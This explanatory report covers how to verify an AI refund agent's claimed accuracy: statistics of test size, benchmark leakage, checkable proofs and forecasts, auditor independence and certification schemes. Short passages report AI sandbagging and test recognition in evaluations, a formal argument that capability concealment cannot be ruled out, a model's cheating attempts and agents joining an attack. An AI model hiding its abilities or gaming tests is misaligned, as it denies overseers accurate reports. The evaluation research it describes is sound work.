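Suppose the agent agrees with the reviewers on 180 of the 200 requests, or 90%. The laboratory has seen only a sample, so it needs a range for the agent's accuracy on all requests of this kind. A common choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* independent cases, it is

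(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. (It is a coincidence that the operator's claim is also 95%.) With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, the centre is 0.892 and the margin 0.042, so the interval runs from about 85% to 93%.

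The result does not support the claimed 95%. If the agent were right 95% of the time, it would score 180 or lower in fewer than three tests out of a thousand.

A higher score might not have confirmed the claim. If the agent had made 190 of 200 decisions correctly, exactly 95%, the interval would run from 91% to 97%. Any score from 184 to 196 leaves 95% inside the interval. The agent would need at least 197 correct decisions for the laboratory to say, by this standard, that its accuracy was above 95%.

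The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes, which could change the verdict. If the reviewers had misjudged four of the 20 disputed requests, the agent's score would rise to 184, and the test would no longer contradict the claim. The laboratory should have a senior reviewer recheck the disputed requests and some on which the agent and the reviewers agreed, because rechecking only the disputed ones could raise the score but not lower it.

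Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. The last column of the table below gives a limit for a different result, in which the agent makes no mistakes.

| Requests tested | 95% interval if 90% are correct | Approximate upper limit on the failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 6% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% | 0.03% |

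The limits in that column come from the rule of three. If each request has a probability *f* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives approximately 3/*n*. So if an agent has no failures in 300 requests, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%.

An independent test may be too small to confirm a very low error rate. If an operator says that its agent pays a large refund to the wrong person less than once in 10,000 requests, a laboratory would need about 30,000 requests without such an error to support the claim with 95% confidence, or about 47,000 if it saw one error. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 200 requests would have about a 2% chance of catching an error. A laboratory can build difficult cases to learn how the agent fails, but those cases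 won't show how often rare failures happen in ordinary business.

Small faults in a test also matter more at high success rates. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing time horizons at 99% reliability, along with the need for many more tasks. If an agent fails on 1% of requests, a sample of 300 should contain about three real failures, and three mislabelled requests would double the apparent failure rate.

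Repeating the same requests gives less information than testing new ones. METR found that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of the same 200 requests therefore produce 1,200 decisions but much less information than 1,200 different requests. The same problem arises if many requests come from one customer or concern one faulty batch of shoes.

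A laboratory can save money by adding cases only while the result remains uncertain. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. But the laboratory must choose the stopping rule in advance, because if it stops whenever the score happens to favour one side, an ordinary confidence interval will contain the true score less often than its stated confidence level implies.

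Even expert tests can be too small to separate good systems. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a 98% score for GPT-6 Astra on TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems. If that means 49 correct answers out of 50, the confidence interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. For First Proof, a score of nine out of ten gives an interval of 60% to 98%, and seven out of ten gives 40% to 89%. These intervals assume that the problems are a random sample of some larger set. Their width doesn't weaken the finding that the systems solved those particular problems, which would be hard work for experts.

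### Why failure is harder to interpret than success

The laboratory's test can refute the claim that the agent, as sold, decides 95% of requests correctly, but it cannot show that the model inside the agent is incapable of 95%, because the model might reach that figure with a better harness.

A model may also score low because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are weaker evidence against sandbagging if the model gave them because it recognised the test.

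*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues formally that testers can't rule out concealment by watching behaviour alone. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. An agent that can't tell day 29 from day 31 has to treat requests on both days alike, so a tester who tries both will catch an error. An agent that can tell them apart may still answer as if it couldn't, and if it imitates the weaker agent perfectly, no further questioning will reveal the difference. Passing the test therefore shows that an agent can make at least this distinction, but an agent that fails may be able to make it too.

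Mahran's proof concerns a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. The proof also assumes that a model with this ability can work out how to imitate a weaker one, which a real model may do imperfectly. Testers with access to a model's internals have other options, such as adding random noise to its weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers have exposed some sandbagging this way, because the noise can make a model that is holding back perform better.

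The asymmetry is mostly harmless for a shop buying a refund agent, because the operator promised a level of performance and is responsible for making the agent deliver it. It matters much more to a regulator who needs to know that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. Even a high score is evidence of ability only after the laboratory has ruled out leaked answers and other shortcuts.

### Public or private test questions

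A public test set lets anyone rerun the test, inspect the questions and find mistakes in the answer key, but its questions can leak into training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

Private questions prevent most of this, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. A company that keeps its benchmark secret while selling services to the developers it ranks could shape the test to suit its clients, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The questions are also harder to keep secret than those in a school examination, because a tester who uses a commercial model has to send it every question, and the provider may store them. METR reduces the risk for open models by using only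 hosting companies that can run its private tasks without keeping the data.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content (its questions, answers and scoring thresholds) private and making its design (what it measures and the evidence that it does so) public. Their closest precedents are the SAT, the American college admission test, and NIST's tests of face recognition software. NIST ran every vendor's software on images the vendors never saw, often kept the images secret afterwards, and published its protocols and results.

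In Taylor (2026), *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor, a former NIST official who helped set up its AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, proposes a public tier of government evaluations. He points out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public too. This comparison supports publishing test methods more than publishing test questions. A good encryption algorithm remains secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, but a test question may lose its value once a developer has trained on it.

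First Proof avoids the choice by using each set of problems once. It keeps them private until the test is over, then publishes the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs. But the organisers need ten new research problems and a room full of experts for every round. The refund laboratory can get new test cases more easily, because customers send the shop requests every day. It can't publish their messages, which contain personal details, but it can publish the refund policy, the sampling method, the scoring rules and the totals.

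### Results that outsiders can check for themselves

Some AI results require much less trust in a tester because anyone with the right tools can check them. Mathematics is the clearest case. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. In August 2026, Taylor wrote that anyone could download the proofs of ten recent OpenAI results and verify them in minutes.

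Lean guarantees only that the statement in the code has been proved, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows how easily the two can differ. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A natural-looking version in Lean leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample and this version is false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it.

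This matters for large releases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results in October 2026. The release contained 722 papers, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly assume that Lean had checked the main result of every paper that came with code.

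Checking a proof can also take more computing power than a laptop has. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Xena's computer ran out of memory checking it. The check succeeded on a machine supplied by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reading the statement of a theorem may be harder still. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the most intricate groups.

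Forecasts offer another kind of direct check. If a system publishes a probability before an event, anyone can later compare it with what happened, and the answer can't have leaked because nobody knew it yet. *FutureEval* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes how the platform gives major models a fixed prompt on open questions and scores their forecasts as the questions resolve.

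Metaculus also compares bots with people. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The *p*-value was 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common if the teams were equally good. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark.

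The score measures the team's performance, so a company selling a single bot can't claim it. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Forecasts are also slow to check, and a single one is very weak evidence of a bot's accuracy. An event that a bot rated 80% likely may not happen even if the estimate was right, so readers need a long record to judge the bot.

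Direct checking works when a task has an exact criterion for success and outsiders can get everything they need to apply it, preferably with much less effort than doing the task takes. Mathematical proofs often qualify, as do forecasts of clearly defined public events and programs with thorough tests. Taylor names engineering, biotechnology and defence as areas where verification lags behind. Even a perfect check of one result doesn't establish how often a model succeeds. A valid proof shows that the model solved that problem, but a reader would also need to know how many others it tried and failed to solve.

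A simple program can't fully check most refund decisions, because questions such as whether a customer wore a coat before returning it depend on evidence that outsiders can't see and on somebody's judgement. But it can check every decision to see whether the agent applied the 30-day limit, refunded the amount the customer had paid, and avoided paying twice. The laboratory can then save its human reviewers for disputes about whether an item was worn.

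### Other shops, later versions and real customers

The laboratory's 90% applies to the particular mixture of requests it tested. Suppose 160 of the 200 requests were routine and the agent got 95% of those right, while the other 40 involved disputed damage and it got 70% right, for a total of 180 correct. In a shop where half the requests involve disputed damage, the same agent would score about 83%. The laboratory should publish results for each type of request so that buyers can recalculate the total for their own mixture. The estimates for the smaller groups will be rough. With 28 correct out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

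A new version may perform quite differently. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best system in First Proof's second round got six or seven of ten problems right in June 2026. By October the best score was nine. But a better average can hide losses on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. An operator that replaces the model inside its agent might therefore raise the overall score but make the agent worse at handling, say, late returns. The shop could rerun a small test after each update, but 50 requests would reveal only a large drop.

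Ordinary use is also messier than a test. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and reports that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Although the refund test used real messages, the customers who wrote them weren't there to answer the agent's questions. In ordinary use, customers can reply, lose patience or send a different photograph. Over time, some will also learn what to say to get a refund, and the agent will face requests that no test sample included.

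## When can the tester be trusted?

So far, we have assumed that the laboratory testing the refund agent has nothing to gain from either result. In practice, the company under test often chooses and pays the tester, and a laboratory that reports a bad result may lose its next contract. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters and how to prevent it comes from an experiment on industrial pollution.

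### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

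- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

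Late in the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at some plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant. The backchecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant could pass without its reading looking suspiciously low.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
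|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and reformed systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform. Firms changed their reporting when the incentives changed, so the false reports were not simply the work of a few dishonest firms.

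The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But a full audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors charging 24,000 were probably skipping measurements.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, released less into the water. The estimate is sensitive to extreme readings from a few plants in the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

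The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The backchecked plants in the old system were not a random sample, so the 59% figure may not hold for the rest of the state.

A group of shops could copy this design by paying into a common fund, drawing a laboratory at random from an approved list, and having a second laboratory rescore a fifth of the first one's work. In a test of 200 refund requests, the second laboratory would rescore 40. If the first had falsified 10% of its scores, the second would have about a 99% chance of rechecking at least one of the falsified scores.

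The two laboratories would also sometimes disagree honestly, so the shops would need to know how often careful reviewers normally differ. Auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat used the same measuring procedures. Two AI laboratories would likewise have to agree on the harness and scoring rules. Otherwise, a laboratory that had tested the agent properly could lose a bonus for matching results.

### Certificates that attract the wrong applicants

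A certificate can mislead even if nobody pays for a false report. If it is easy to obtain, the businesses that want it most may be those that customers would otherwise distrust, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose 1,000 companies sell refund agents and 100 of them exaggerate their accuracy. Sixty of the exaggerators apply for an easy certificate because they need something to reassure buyers, but only 180 of the 900 honest sellers apply. If the certifier approves every applicant, 25% of certified sellers exaggerate, compared with about 5% of uncertified sellers, so a buyer would do better to choose a seller without the certificate. If the certifier catches 54 of the 60 exaggerators, the share among certified sellers falls to about 3%.

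Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated checks on websites. The company gave each sign-up form its own email address to measure spam, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

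A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Complicated sites might be both more likely to seek a seal and more likely to fail an automated check, so he also looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Among those, TRUSTe's seal was still associated with less trustworthy sites.

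The finding that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones applies only to popular sites. Edelman also reports that 3.4% of all 1,554 sites certified by TRUSTe as of January 2006 were untrustworthy, but gives no matching figure for less popular sites without a seal. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week to people who registered. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

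TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every applicant who passed had to make changes first. That is evidence of some screening, but a rejection rate doesn't show whether the certifier rejected the right applicants. In the refund example, rejecting 12% of applicants at random would leave the share of exaggerators at 25%.

Edelman's comparison with a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, is less conclusive. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Only 3 of BBBOnLine's 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy, but with so few sites, the difference from the 2.5% rate could be due to chance. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage also held among more complex sites, although the coefficient in his table is negative and not statistically significant. The detailed checks were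 slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

### Access, money and permission to publish

AI testers often depend on the companies they test for access as well as fees. A testing laboratory can buy the refund agent like any other customer, but only a developer can provide a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that developers provide this access voluntarily and quotes one explanation that, as a result, testers "have to stay on their good side". The article links this dependence to short testing periods and limited access.

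*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give testers access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the tester publishes. Readers may therefore see only the results that both sides were willing to release.

OpenAI groups its outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks. Only an independent evaluation could produce a second performance figure, so a buyer who reads that outside experts assessed a model should ask which of these they did.

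METR labels its model reports either "Partnership", as with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, or "No company involvement", as in its report on DeepSeek and Qwen models. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat despite the partnership, which is a reason to take its reports seriously. But published reports can't show how often other testers withhold such findings.

Payment can take less obvious forms than a fee. In 2026, METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents had taken part. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running its models. Credits are less tempting than cash because METR could spend them only on computing, but an investigator who relies on that many credits from the company under investigation would find it hard to continue if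 the company withdrew them.

METR's investigation also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The two models may have shared blind spots, even if nobody at OpenAI tried to influence the inquiry.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo also reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. Brookings (2026), in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

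A tester with access to everything a company provides can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the refund operator shows the laboratory all its decision logs, but the logs leave out requests that the agent passed to staff. The laboratory could check every entry and still overestimate the agent's accuracy. It needs evidence that the records are complete and unaltered, and the freedom to choose its own test.

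### Whether companies act on the findings

An honest test may also have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

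Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but took binding action in only one case.

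Companies may have fixed some of the problems counted in the 86% privately, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, so the figure is not the share of findings they ignored. The researchers also counted safety findings, so it doesn't estimate how often companies correct exaggerated performance claims. But a private fix is of limited use to outsiders, who can't tell whether it worked. A shop that commissions a test of the refund agent could avoid this problem with a contract that requires the operator to answer each adverse finding in writing and pay for a retest.

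### Proposed remedies

#### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident readers can be in the audit's conclusions, not how well the company performed.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The report describes this as the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline for advanced AI. At the second level, auditors have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company,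 but neither this level nor the third is feasible yet.

The levels would at least stop a brief test from looking as thorough as a deep investigation. But they would not remove the auditor's incentive to please the client, so the proposal adds disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry.

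Brundage and colleagues say only that people should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that reducing this dependence should be central to any reform, since independent payment and assignment were half of the package that worked there. The report's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which could gain work if audits became common. Buyers should know about this interest, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

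#### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence comes in degrees and has three parts. Their protocol grades each part from 0 to 3.

| Part of independence | Grade 0 for the refund agent | Grade 3 for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The operator reviews its own agent | Another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
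| What the auditor shares with the agent | An AI reviewer runs on the same model | A person or a fixed program repeats the important checks |
| Who could have altered the evidence | The agent gives its own account of what it did | Technical protections expose records that the operator fabricated or changed |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. METR's inquiry would score poorly on shared components where a conclusion rested only on the investigating model, and much better where staff had repeated the work by hand.

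The case for the shared-components grade is partly mathematical. Suppose the refund agent fails to recognise a forged receipt with probability *p*, an AI reviewer fails with the same probability, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and the failures are independent, 1% of forged receipts get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and to 10% if it is 1, in which case the reviewer adds nothing.

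Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not solve the problem. If each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* reviewers are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than two independent reviewers, however many the laboratory adds. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

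Their own headline figure is much less certain. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In the model behind this figure, they assume that a shared cause accounts for 90% of the faults missed by an auditor from the same model family, and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. Nobody has measured this rate in real audits.

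The lowest-grade rule also discards information, because an audit graded 3, 3 and 0 gets the same overall result as one graded 0 throughout, so readers need to see all three grades. None of the grades covers the quality of the test itself, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. An independent auditor with tamper-proof logs can still ask the wrong question or examine only part of the agent's work. The protocol addresses partial records by requiring a separate statement of what each important record covers and leaves out.

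#### Accreditation

Accreditation would exclude testers that lack the skill or the procedures to do the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme with several tiers and specialisms, along with a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

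Credentials alone are not enough, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they filed the false reports. An accreditation body would also need to repeat some of its auditors' tests and remove auditors whose results were unreliable. The methods are also unsettled, and AISI considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that an AI system is safe. This is less of a problem for the refund agent, because a laboratory can define a wrong decision and count how often the agent makes one.

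#### California's laws and the federal proposals

California has made part of this programme law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. Stan reported shortly before the signing that the bill requires a state agency to certify these organisations by January 2028.

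The other law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An ordinary accuracy test of the refund agent would probably fall outside this definition, so a laboratory's registration would be weak evidence that it could run such a test well.

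The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled. A company selling in several states might then face different requirements in each. OpenAI supported both bills, although the new verifiers could test its products. Its support doesn't show that the laws are weak, because their effect will depend on how strictly the state chooses and supervises verifiers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing an earlier law on advanced AI will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

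Developers are also considering a national body of their own. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body could make access routine. But if the developers also controlled its budget and rules, it would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client.

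Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three competing proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs, would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

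The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Because they would have a legal right to be there, they would depend less on a developer's goodwill, though they might still need its staff to explain internal records. The three bills are mainly meant to keep dangerous models from reaching the public, so a shop that doubts the refund agent's 95% figure would still have to find a tester and decide who should pay.

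## What do certificates and compliance records say about competence?

A shop that asks the refund operator for evidence is more likely to receive certificates than test results, because the operator already has certificates for large customers who ask for them before signing. Most show that the operator has certain policies and controls, such as a rule that a manager approves each new release, and sometimes that its staff followed them. Such records don't verify the 95% figure, which is a claim about performance, because a well-run company can still sell an agent that makes many wrong decisions.

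### What the common documents examine

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. A certified operator has to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, decide what to measure, audit itself and correct problems. The certifier checks that these routines exist and that staff use them. But the operator sets its own targets. An operator that aims for 85% correct refund decisions, measures the rate every month and acts when the rate falls can meet the standard, even if its agent makes far fewer than 95% of those decisions correctly.

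A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

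Processing integrity comes closest to competence, because it concerns complete, accurate and timely processing. For the refund agent, an auditor might examine the control that compares each payment with the amount approved. That control would catch a payment of $400 where the agent had approved $40, but it would not show whether the customer deserved the $40. Buyers often don't read far enough to notice the difference. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that relax and move on once a vendor hands over its SOC 2 report. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) recommends evaluating the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings.

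#### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Under the procedure called internal control, the provider does this without any outside involvement. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

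The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The body reviews the quality system and the documentation, and it can demand more evidence or run its own tests.

Most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring, go through internal control. Biometric systems generally need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the official standards. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's obligations for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory.

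The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage. The provider must state the level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. This gives the buyer a specific figure to hold the provider to, but under internal control the provider reports that figure itself.

Providers do not have to complete these assessments yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

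The refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the shop shouldn't expect a conformity assessment even after 2027. Customers still have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the omnibus did not postpone the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people.

### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1 goes further than these documents because it includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

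According to Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, AIUC helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and software, then tests the working agent for made-up answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools, harmful output and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a message to take control of the agent. An auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that auditors inspect the production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit is annual.

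This testing examines the product much more closely than a management-system audit does, but most of the tests are attempts to make the agent misbehave. The refund agent could resist every attack and still wrongly refuse one honest customer in ten. The test for made-up answers is more relevant to competence, because an agent that invents a clause in the returns policy will get some decisions wrong. But an agent that invents nothing can still misjudge whether a customer wore a coat.

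The division of work also weakens the certificate's independence. AIUC writes the standard, prepares applicants for it and runs the tests, so it is partly assessing work it helped to improve. Schellman says it only assesses and gives no advice, which separates the final decision from the preparation, but AIUC's test results are part of the evidence for that decision.

Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and Schellman, offers a counterargument. AIUC connects certification to insurance through Lloyd's of London, so the tester has something to lose if a certified agent fails. The tester therefore has a reason to test hard for failures that lead to insured losses. It has less reason to look for ordinary mistakes, such as failing to give a customer a $40 refund, because they are unlikely to lead to an insurance claim.

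The podcast also presents the adversarial tests as pass or fail. A buyer would learn more from the number of successful attacks. If the agent withstood 3,000 independent attacks, the rule of three would put its failure rate on similar attacks below about 0.1%. If an agent could pass even when 30 of the 3,000 attacks succeeded, the observed rate would be 1%, which is high for an agent that can pay out money.

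The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries in its registry. The mark shows buyers that a company has a certificate, but it doesn't include any scores. The podcast's description mentions a 100-page audit report, and the shop should ask the operator for this report and the latest quarterly results.

### How to read a certificate

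If the refund operator sends the shop an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, the shop should check five things.

| What to check | What the documents might say | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The AIUC-1 certificate covers a "customer support assistant" | The refund agent may be a different product |
| System version | AIUC tested release 3.1 | The operator is now selling release 4.0, with a new model inside |
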